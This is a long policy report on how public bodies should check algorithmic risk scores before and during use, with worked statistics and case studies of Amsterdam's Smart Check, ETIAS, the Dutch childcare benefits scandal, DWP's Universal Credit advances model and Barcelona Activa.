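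| Does the model contain any unlawful reason? | Tests can confirm one, but can't rule out others |
| Are the person's data correct? | No |
| May the office count this criterion against people? | No, although tests can show whether it predicts anything |

The comparison with aspirin is therefore limited. A drug's effect on a patient needs no legal justification, but an authority may single out a claimant only on permitted grounds. Tests are better at showing that a system is faulty than at showing that it is lawful. If honest people in group B were flagged three times as often as other honest claimants, that would justify stopping the benefit office's system until someone found the cause. Equal error rates, however, would leave open whether the system had used an unlawful criterion in individual cases. The Swedish agency could drop its model without knowing why it picked so many women, but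 it would have needed to know why to repair it.

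## What must be checked before a system is used?

Rotterdam never ran the script that would have checked its welfare model for bias, but the city could have found much of the bias without it. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who examined the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy could have seen its biases before it was used. For example, the model used what case workers wrote about people's looks to score fraud risk, and the city could have questioned that without test data.

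It makes sense to check the law, the purpose and the choice of data first, because these checks need only documents and argument. An office that fails them can save the expense of testing a model it may not use.

### Seven checks and the evidence that passes them

| Check | Evidence that passes it |
|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose | A legal provision that allows this use of these data, and a purpose narrow enough to rule some uses out |
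| Need for each data source | What the system would miss without the source, and the source's error rate in a checked sample |
| Evidence for each criterion | Figures showing that it predicts the outcome, including within the groups it affects most, and a legal argument for using it |
| Validation | Precision, recall and false positive rate on cases that played no part in building the model |
| Error rates by group | The same figures for each group, with margins of error |
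| Cut-off | The number of right and wrong flags at several possible cut-offs, and reasons for the choice |
| Plan for stopping | Results that would end the use, an official who must act on them, and a procedure to fall back on |

If the benefit office defines the system's purpose as finding overpaid claims, it can't pass the scores to the immigration service. A broader purpose, such as "protecting public funds", would rule out almost no uses.

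The office can test whether it needs a data source by removing the source and seeing which flags disappear. In its points table, a missed appointment rarely decides the result. Suppose it decides the result for 15 of the 1,000 flagged claims, and two of those 15 contain an overpayment. The office would be reading the appointment logs of 10,000 claimants to find two more overpayments, and a supervisor could reasonably tell it to stop.

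Validation needs fresh cases because a model can fit the cases it learned from and still fail on new ones. The office should draw them at random, and how many it needs depends on what it is measuring. Suppose it investigates 1,000 random claims, 200 of them from group B, and finds that 5% in each group are overpaid. The false positive rates of 5.8% in group A and 18.9% in group B then have margins of error of about 2 and 6 percentage points, so the gap is clearly real. But the sample contains only ten overpaid claims from group B, so a recall of 40% for that group has a margin of error of about 30 points. Reducing that to 10 points would take around 90 overpaid claims, and the office would have to investigate some 1,800 claims from group B to find them. A supervisor should be suspicious of an office that reports equal recall for a small group without saying how many cases the figure covers.

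When choosing a cut-off, the office should look at the results for the claims that a lower cut-off would add. At 5 points, it flags 1,000 claims and finds 200 overpayments. If it would flag 1,600 and find 250 at 4 points, the extra 600 investigations would find only 50 overpayments, a precision of 8%, compared with 5% for random selection. The overall precision obscures this, because it would fall only from 20% to 16%. The office may have good reasons to accept the lower cut-off, for instance if the extra overpayments are very large. It should write those reasons down before launch, when it can't yet adjust them to fit the results.

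Before using the system, the office should also decide what results would lead it to suspend use, such as precision that stays below 15% for three months or a false positive rate for one group that is more than twice another's. Setting these limits in advance makes it harder to explain away bad figures later. The office also needs staff who can still select claims without the system.

### Changes that require a new check

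An office should repeat the relevant checks, which may not be all seven, when it adds a data source, changes a criterion or weight, retrains the model, moves the cut-off, applies the system to new people or attaches a heavier consequence to a flag. If it lowers the cut-off, it needs new error rates and new reasons. If it decides to suspend payments during a review, it needs to check the legal basis again. It should also repeat the relevant checks after changes outside the model, such as the shift in Allegheny County's benefit records.

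### What the law requires before use

Four sets of rules require some of these checks: the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); the EU's AI Act; Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making; and memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget. They differ in whether they cover a simple points table written by officials and in who sees the results.

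| Rule | Covers a hand-written points table? | Who checks before use | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | The office, and the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Nothing, unless the office publishes it |
| AI Act | Probably not | Mostly the developer and the office | A database entry, except for policing, migration and borders |
| Canada's directive | Yes | The department, with an expert review for all but the lowest level | The result of the assessment |
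| M-25-21 | Probably not | The agency | An inventory of AI uses |

Under the GDPR, an office must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The office must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. This covers the first two checks well, but the GDPR prescribes no error rates or validation. The office must consult the data protection authority only if its own assessment concludes that a high risk would remain, which gives it a reason to conclude that none would. The assessment is also not required for processing that lawmakers assessed when they passed the underlying law. The Dutch State made a similar argument in the SyRI case, without success.

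The AI Act requires closer checks of the model itself. It classes AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to grant or reclaim essential benefits, or to assess the risk of reoffending or the risk that travellers pose. The developer must document the system's design choices, data, tests and accuracy, including its accuracy for particular groups, and for most of these uses it certifies its own compliance. The public body that uses the system must then carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers how often and on whom it will use the system, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The body sends the results to the market surveillance authority and registers its use of the system in an EU database. A city that builds its own model must meet the requirements for both developers and users.

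These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Systems already in use get more time. The AI Act of 2024 exempts older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly, but sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for those meant for public authorities. The European Commission's draft of the Omnibus kept that deadline but counted any system launched before the later starting date as old. Under that draft, an office that launched a model in November 2027 could avoid the duties for more than two and a half years if it made no significant design changes, which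 gives offices a reason to launch early and put off repairs.

Canada's 2019 directive requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result before they put a system into production. They must also test for unintended bias and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. The answers produce a percentage score that places the system on one of four levels. At the third and fourth levels, which begin above 50%, a person must make the final decision. However, the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and good answers about safeguards reduce the score by 15%. With that reduction, a system with a raw score of 55% would drop to the second level, where a person is not required to make the final decision.

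In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's rules for federal agencies in April 2025 but kept many of the checks for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their data and likely effects, have someone outside the development team review them, and stop using any that do not meet the requirements. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. In December 2025, another memorandum, M-26-04, added rules on buying language models but did not replace these checks.

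The memorandum counts AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency could argue that a flag isn't a principal basis for a decision, because it only selects a case for review. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to the state offices in Florida and Michigan that are buying software to check food-aid cases.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

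Amsterdam did more before launch than any of these rules would have required. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Case workers were making that choice, and more than half of the investigations they triggered found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and have more of the investigations be justified, as a share of the total. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

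The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a version of the generalised additive model, so people could see how each feature affected a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

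The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city dropped some variables in response, including age. In March 2022 the Participation Council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring all of them was disproportionate.

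The city then ran a trial that had no consequences for applicants. It used the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured the bias of its case workers, which agencies rarely do. The case workers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

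How large the model's bias was depends on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

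Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on that measure and 70% worse off on the false positive rate. The gaps differ because investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. The city's measure divides errors by the whole group, which makes them look rarer in a group with a smaller share of honest applicants. The measure is a defensible way to share out a burden, but an honest applicant needs the false positive rate to know her own risk.

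The developers then reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved it. The gap between Western and non-Western nationals nearly disappeared. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than case workers in internal tests. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

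In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than case workers had and was hardly better at finding the people who should be flagged. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Sources disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better than case workers relies on figures from an earlier period.

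Part of the failure arose because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while case workers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the real share was 7% and the cases were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on an even split would correspond to only about a 9% chance that a person deserved investigation. The cut-off would have had to be around 0.94 to correspond to a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but has no similar explanation for the reversed bias.

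The team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The team's manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible city official, ended the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports could not see individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A supervisor who has to rely on figures from the office she is checking would face the same problem.

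### How ETIAS makes its screening rules

ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, has both kinds of assessment written into its legal basis. Article 33 of the regulation, *The ETIAS screening rules*, defines the rules as an algorithm that profiles applicants by comparing their data with specific risk indicators. A document published by the European Parliament describes how officials get from statistics to indicators:

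1. They collect statistics and other information on security, illegal immigration and epidemics, such as which groups of visitors often overstay.
2. From these, they work out which sets of characteristics are associated with each risk.
3. The Commission specifies the risks.
4. The ETIAS Central Unit, which belongs to the EU border agency Frontex, turns them into indicators.

The regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist* lists the data that can make up an indicator: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation. An indicator may never be based solely on sex or age, and it may never use information that reveals race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, disability or several other characteristics. The Central Unit must assess each indicator before use and evaluate it afterwards, and must consult a Screening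 Board before introducing, revising or deleting one. When an application matches an indicator, an official in one of the member states reviews it manually.

Suppose 4% of earlier visitors with a certain combination of age, city and occupation overstayed, compared with 1% of all visitors. An indicator based on that combination would have some statistical support, but 96 of every 100 people it flagged would have gone home on time. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), complained that the draft decision on these risks had no rules for evaluating the indicators. It wanted the evaluation to look for discrimination and to compare how many people were profiled as a risk with how many were finally refused. In separate comments that month, it asked for indicators that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible.

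The comparison with refusals is useful but easy to misread, because a refusal is the authorities' own act, like a child's removal from home in Allegheny County. If officials tend to refuse the people the system flags, a poor indicator will look accurate.

A second problem is the permitted data. An advisory Fundamental Rights Guidance Board has warned that nationality and place of residence, both on the regulation's list, can stand in for race or ethnic origin. *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026), by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, cites the board's example of a traveller from Detroit, where about 80% of the population is Black. Checking an indicator against the list therefore can't settle whether it is lawful, so someone has to examine each combination of data. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, reports that the board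 discussed both the ex-ante and ex-post evaluations at a meeting in April 2026.

Meanwhile, ETIAS was missing a much more basic check, its data protection impact assessment. In a report published in March 2026 and covering the previous April to September, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the system would not have one. It blamed continuing legal uncertainty on the Commission, which had not issued guidance due in 2024. The legal basis is also in dispute. The Belgian human-rights league that had challenged the passenger-data law has brought a case about Belgium's broad definition of a security risk, and the EU's highest court must decide whether that definition is compatible with the rule that authorities may process data only for specific purposes.

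ETIAS is not yet running. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since announced a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* (2026). Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* cites a Polish newspaper's report that Warsaw expects it between April and June. The month could matter because, as Statewatch noted before the Omnibus, the AI Act exempts EU information systems that start before 2 August 2027 until at least the end of 2030. If ETIAS uses AI, that exemption would cover a launch in June but not one in September.

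### What outsiders can learn from the paperwork

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in it. The register has fields for each system's name, users, purpose, data sources, developer and intended results. These help with the first two checks on the list, though 24.4% of entries don't specify the data. The paper describes no fields for the evidence behind a criterion, error rates, the cut-off or the conditions for stopping.

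The register's entry for Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods, has almost no information on how officers review its matches or whether they must act on them. Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process visa applications, isn't listed under that name. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies have entries.

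Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments, and they cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published one. Some of those tools may fall outside the directive, so the figure is not quite a compliance rate. Das and colleagues did not test any of the systems, and some may be much better run than their entries suggest. A journalist or claimant can use the register to find a system's name and then ask for the remaining details, but nobody could use it to judge whether a risk score works.

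A register entry can also mislead when it is out of date. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists four completed risk assessments and marks the model as out of use. But the version last edited in September 2025 still describes the model as treating most groups more equally than case workers did and as selecting applications better. The pilot contradicted the claim about selection and cast serious doubt on the claim about equal treatment. A data scientist in another city who consulted the entry for ideas would find a recommendation for a model that Amsterdam had abandoned almost two years before that edit.

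### When checks become a formality

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thinks the city used every recommended tool and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He believes past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what people will do next, and that no bias test can change that. He also warned that correcting for nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against, for example, migrant women in certain postcodes. The widened gap for parents suggests he was right to worry about side effects.

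The order of events supports him. City employees first consulted the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design had begun, and continued the project after the council rejected it. Elected city councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt they were being informed rather than asked. By then, the team had spent years trying to make the model fair, but nobody with the power to stop it had publicly debated whether the city should score applicants at all. The first check, on legal basis and purpose, is of little use if it takes place after the model is finished.

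The checks did, however, end the Smart Check project. The city had decided in advance to judge the pilot on bias and effectiveness, the model failed on both, and an elected politician stopped it after about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, had used its model for four years. Smart Check had passed the reviews based on documents and consultations, but the trial on live cases revealed its problems. This is a reason to ask offices for fewer descriptions of risk and more measurements of how systems perform, checked where possible by an independent body, which SyRI lacked.

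A model can repeat one mistake across every application, which justifies strict tests, but an office that measures only the new system can't tell whether rejecting it protects anyone. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. After its pilot, Amsterdam went back to using case workers, although its own analysis had found that their selections were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its case workers but has postponed it several times.

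## What must be checked once a system is in use?

Amsterdam found out during a pilot that Smart Check did not work. A system that passes its pilot can still go wrong years later, even if its code stays the same, because the people it scores and the records it uses keep changing. Its approval therefore covers only the conditions under which it was tested.

### How a sound system goes wrong

Statisticians call this gradual loss of fit "drift". Suppose rents rise in the benefit office's town, and 400 honest claimants with varying wages move in with other claimants, so each now scores 5 points. The system flags 1,400 claims instead of 1,000 but still finds only 200 overpayments, so its precision falls from 20% to 14%. If precision stays that low for three months, it breaches the 15% limit at which the office had planned to suspend the system.

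Precision can fall even when the system works as well as before. Suppose employers start to report wages directly to the office, and the number of overpaid claims drops from 500 to 250. If the system still finds 40% of them and still wrongly flags 8.4% of honest claimants, its precision falls to about 11%. The office then has less reason to investigate so many people, but new weights would not help much. A fall below the minimum precision should therefore trigger an inquiry into the cause as well as a pause.

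Changes in the records can do as much damage, as they did in Allegheny County.

A system can also distort the evidence about itself. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) argues that agencies train fraud models on past enforcement records, which over-represent poor people and minorities because authorities watched them more closely. The model then treats this over-representation as a sign of risk. He gives no measurements of this effect, and whether it occurs depends on what the agency assumes about people it never investigated.

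Suppose a neighbouring office has 10,000 claims, half of them from people who share an address. Overpaid claims are equally common in both halves, but the office suspects people who share an address and investigates them four times as often as the others.

| | Shared address | No shared address |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Overpaid | 250 | 250 |
| Investigated | 800 | 200 |
| Overpayments found | 40 | 10 |
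| Found, as a share of all claims | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Found, as a share of investigated claims | 5% | 5% |

If the office trains a model on all 10,000 claims and counts every uninvestigated claim as correct, the model will predict that overpayments are four times as likely among people who share an address. Suppose the office then uses all 1,000 investigations on people who share an address. It finds 50 overpayments among them and none elsewhere, so its records seem to confirm the model's prediction.

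Training only on investigated claims avoids this error, because the rates in the last row are equal. But if the office investigated nobody in the second group for a year, it would have no recent data on that group, and a new kind of overpayment could spread there unnoticed.

### Checking single cases and checking the system

Ex-post supervision takes place at two levels: courts and ombudsmen review single cases, and auditors review the system over time. Most of the tools serve both, in different ways:

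| Tool | Use in a single case | Use across the system |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Show the data and version behind one score | Show how many other people the same fault affected |
| Change records | Show which weights and cut-off applied that day | Show whether each change went through a new check |
| Complaints | Bring the case to a supervisor | Show where similar faults cluster |
| Error rates by group | Suggest what to look for in the file | Show who bears the wrong flags |
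| Stop rules | Halt the recovery of money until someone has settled the dispute | Halt the system until someone has found the cause |

A complaint about one case can help a supervisor find others with the same error. Suppose Anna, whom the benefit office flagged because of her former lodger, complains. The supervisor confirms from the log that the system read an outdated address, and the office corrects Anna's record. The supervisor can then search the logs for everyone else whose shared address came from an equally old entry.

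Complaints alone are a poor guide to a system's errors, because people complain only if they know that something has happened to them and suspect a mistake. A person the system flagged may see only a letter asking for payslips. Complaints also can't reveal overpayments that the system missed, since the people who received them have no reason to complain.

Error rates by group also need careful interpretation because some differences will arise by chance. An office that compares ten groups every month makes 120 comparisons a year, so at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it should expect about six false alarms a year even if nothing is wrong. If it acts only when a group exceeds the threshold in two successive months, it should expect a false alarm roughly once every three years, but a real problem would continue for a month longer.

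### Drawing a random control sample

The benefit office finds 200 overpayments among the 1,000 claims it flags. A random control sample lets it estimate how many it misses among the other 9,000:

1. A program draws 600 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random, so that each has a 1 in 15 chance.
2. Reviewers investigate them as thoroughly as flagged claims, without knowing which are which.
3. They find an overpayment in 20 of the 600, or 3.3%.
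4. The office applies that rate to all 9,000 claims and estimates that it missed 300 overpayments.

Another draw would have produced a slightly different number. The standard error of a share *p* found in a sample of *n* cases is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.033 × 0.967 / 600) ≈ 0.0073

or 0.73 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% range of about 1.9% to 4.8%, which means roughly 170 to 430 missed overpayments.

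The office's best estimate of its recall is therefore 200 out of 500, or 40%, with a range of 32% to 54%. The false positive rate is much more certain, at 8.3% to 8.5%, because a few hundred missed cases hardly change the number of honest claimants.

If the reviewers had found 60 overpayments among the 600, the office would have missed about 900 overpayments, and its recall would be 18%. If they had found none, recall would almost certainly be above 80%. Precision would be 20% in both cases.

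Random selection makes 580 people with nothing wrong find their papers and wait, in addition to the 800 whom the system wrongly flagged. An authority that investigates someone at random can't point to anything about that person that justifies the investigation. But random selection treats everyone alike and casts no suspicion on anyone, as long as the office tells people how it chose them. It also produces the only reliable evidence on whether the system treats people fairly, as the random cases in Sweden did.

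Checking fewer claims, or checking them less thoroughly, would reduce the burden but give the office less information. With 150 claims instead of 600, the estimate of missed overpayments would range from about 40 to 560, and recall from 26% to 83%, which is too wide to be of much use. Lighter checks bother people less, but if they catch only half of the overpayments, the office will find 10 instead of 20 and put its recall at 57% instead of 40%, making the system look better than it is. A better way to reduce the burden is to keep paying people while their claims are under review, which loses no information.

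Spreading the sample over the year, at 50 claims a month, protects against seasonal effects. But each month's batch would contain only one or two overpayments, too few to reveal a sudden change. To detect one, the office has to watch figures it gets every day, such as the number of flags, the precision and the share of claimants who meet each criterion.

The random sample can also break the loop in the neighbouring office. If reviewers checked 600 claims drawn at random from all 10,000, they would expect to find about 15 overpayments in each half. A model trained on those cases would have no basis for penalising a shared address.

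### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the best-known failure to supervise a system already in use, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, as O'Sullivan recounts. The government had presented its automated system as replacing officials' discretion with objective risk scoring. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority did not publish its findings until July 2020. It concluded that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including as an indicator in this model. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

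O'Sullivan writes that the system penalised dual nationality and low income. The data protection authority's finding about the model concerned whether an applicant was Dutch. The regulator separately criticised the tax authority for keeping old records of dual nationality.

The model was also only one cause of the harm. Many families came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency. Officials then reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, a practice that would have ruined people no matter how the tax authority had selected them.

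Parents went to court, but for years the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh recovery rule, changing its position only in 2019. The judges examined one family's file at a time. A single file might show that a mother had paid too little of her own share of the costs, but not that the model gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch. Seven years of reviewing individual decisions did not reveal that pattern, because finding it required looking at the model or comparing many cases.

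In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government, tested nine algorithms in use against a fixed set of requirements on governance, data and models, privacy, and security. Three met all the requirements. Of the other six, one was a police system for predicting where crimes would occur, which the police had not checked for bias. Another was a program for assessing passport photos, which the office responsible for identity data had outsourced and could not verify how well it worked. Because the auditors chose which nine to test, the result doesn't show what share of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

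In 2024 the same auditors did a broader but less detailed review, asking 70 public bodies about their use of AI and counting 433 systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% of the 433 appeared in the public algorithm register. If an office never assessed a system's risks, it has nothing to compare the system's later performance against.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

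Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) monitors one of its models and has published some of the results. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance if they can't wait for their first payment. A machine-learning model scores each request, and staff review those it rates as high-risk before deciding whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, describes this model as the department's only machine-learning model in use on a large scale.

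The department mixes a random control sample into the reviews, so staff also receive some requests that the model rated as low-risk. They are not told which requests the model flagged or what the scores were. This is good design, because reviewers may look harder at a request if they know the model flagged it. However, it also means that neither the reviewer nor the claimant can trace a wrong refusal to the model. According to the official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, claimants appeal in the usual way, and there is no separate process for decisions that began with the model. The department therefore needs the logs to connect a successful appeal with a score.

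According to the assessment, the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as the control sample. The assessment describes this sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which probably means that the department draws the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembles all requests. The phrase can't mean that each group makes up half the sample, because the share of fraudulent requests in the sample would then be at least half the share among high-risk requests, and the model could be at most twice as effective.

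On that reading, the figure of 2.9 still says little about how much fraud the model misses. The following always holds:

precision / share of all cases with something wrong = recall / share of all cases flagged

For the invented benefit office, this is 20% / 5% = 40% / 10% = 4. The DWP model's recall must therefore be 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. If it flags 1% of requests, it finds 2.9% of the fraud, and if it flags 20%, it finds 58%. The scale of the model's use is withheld from the transparency record, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

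The assessment says the model "contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of the problem". But in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior official, wrote to MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Before the department tightened its controls, there had been around 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth between £100 million and £150 million. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* called his figures the first public ones on the model's effect.

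Other controls may have prevented most of the fraud before the model could find it. But Schofield also conceded that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. It estimates the amount of fraud from wider statistics, at between nothing and £60 million a year. The model saves less than £1.7 million a year, so it could be catching nearly all of the money that gets past the other controls or less than 3% of it. The control sample ought to narrow this range, but presumably it is too small or its checks are not thorough enough.

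### What the fairness figures show

For each group, DWP compared how often the model referred requests to staff and how often staff then refused payment, which the department counts as a correct referral. These are some of the results:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
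| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35–44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The department is satisfied when both ratios point the same way, because more frequent referrals then go with more frequent fraud. The ratios pointed in opposite directions for applicants aged 55 to 65, who were at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred as those aged 35 to 44. Referrals of foreign nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, but foreign applicants were referred so much more often that they were still about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred. A random sample of requests, split by nationality, could show whether fraud is more common among those from foreign nationals.

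DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It kept the model running and said it would retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It argued that a person always makes the decision and that referral delays payment by a median of only one day. It also pointed out that fraudsters lie about themselves, so a false request may give an invented age or nationality. That last argument has some merit, but a real 60-year-old whose request resembles a false one may still be referred.

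The figure of one day covers only requests that staff approved, so it leaves out people whom they wrongly refused. Worse, every wrong refusal counts as a correct referral and makes the model look better. The department could measure how often this happens by having other staff re-examine a random sample of refusals.

The 2025 assessment covered only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law: age. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the others, and too few of those the model rated as high-risk did so to meet the department's 70% threshold. The internal analysis of February 2024, described in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, also covered disability and marital status. The 2025 assessment uses reported illness and joint claims by couples, but neither can stand in for a protected characteristic, according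 to the assessment. It does not show whether the model treats people of different ethnic origins equally.

The department has not published a rule for when to stop using this model. Its transparency record says the department retrains the model after a "significant reduction in performance" or if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but gives no figure for either. The 2025 assessment found disparities, and the department kept using the model.

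### The new trial for Universal Credit reviews

The department is now testing a second use of machine learning, to choose claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect, and they are run on a large scale because they save more than they cost. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, a report on the department's work, puts the estimated savings at £581 million over three years, more than the department had expected. However, only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24%, so four in five claimants went through a review that found no error.

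If a model raised that share to 25%, the department could find the same number of incorrect claims with a fifth fewer reviews. But IBTimes UK reports only that Sarah Healey, the department's current permanent secretary, would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The department should state the performance it expects as a number before it sees the results.

The trial also needs a comparison, which the department could get by randomly splitting its reviews between claims chosen by the model and claims chosen the current way. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 reviews of each kind, which is few for a programme of this size. Without a split, an unrelated fall in errors could make a good model look bad. Amsterdam may have made this mistake in its pilot.

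DWP could measure the model's recall without any extra investigations, because it already examines samples of claims to estimate fraud and error for its accounts. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) says that this sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, including spending on Universal Credit. The department could run the trial model on the sampled claims and count how many of the incorrect ones the model would have flagged. To do this, the department would need the claims as they stood before the investigation, which is another reason to keep logs.

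There is reason to check the results by group from the start. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, based on internal documents, reports disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in the advances model and several pilot tools. Big Brother Watch campaigns against such systems, but the department's own published figures also show disparities by age and nationality, at least for the advances model.

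Parliament has asked for such figures with little success. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In its reply, published by UK Parliament, the department denied using such models to refer claims "directly" and gave none of these figures. It had published referral ratios by age for the advances model fifteen months earlier.

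### Five years of records in Barcelona

A system's fairness can change a great deal between audits. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, between September 2017 and September 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send employers a shortlist. The system selects people for jobs rather than for investigation, but few audits of risk scores cover such a long period.

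In 2017, the share of men who reached a shortlist was about 6.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. By 2022, the gap was less than 1.3 points. An auditor who checked only once would have called the system unfair in 2017 but might have seen little wrong in 2022, although the records show no retraining or deliberate change.

Part of the improvement reflects a fall in the share of all candidates who reached a shortlist, from about 18% to 9% over the same years. If women's relative disadvantage had stayed the same, this fall alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points. The further drop to 1.3 points suggests that women's relative position did improve. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the process had become fairer or a different mix of people and vacancies had produced the change.

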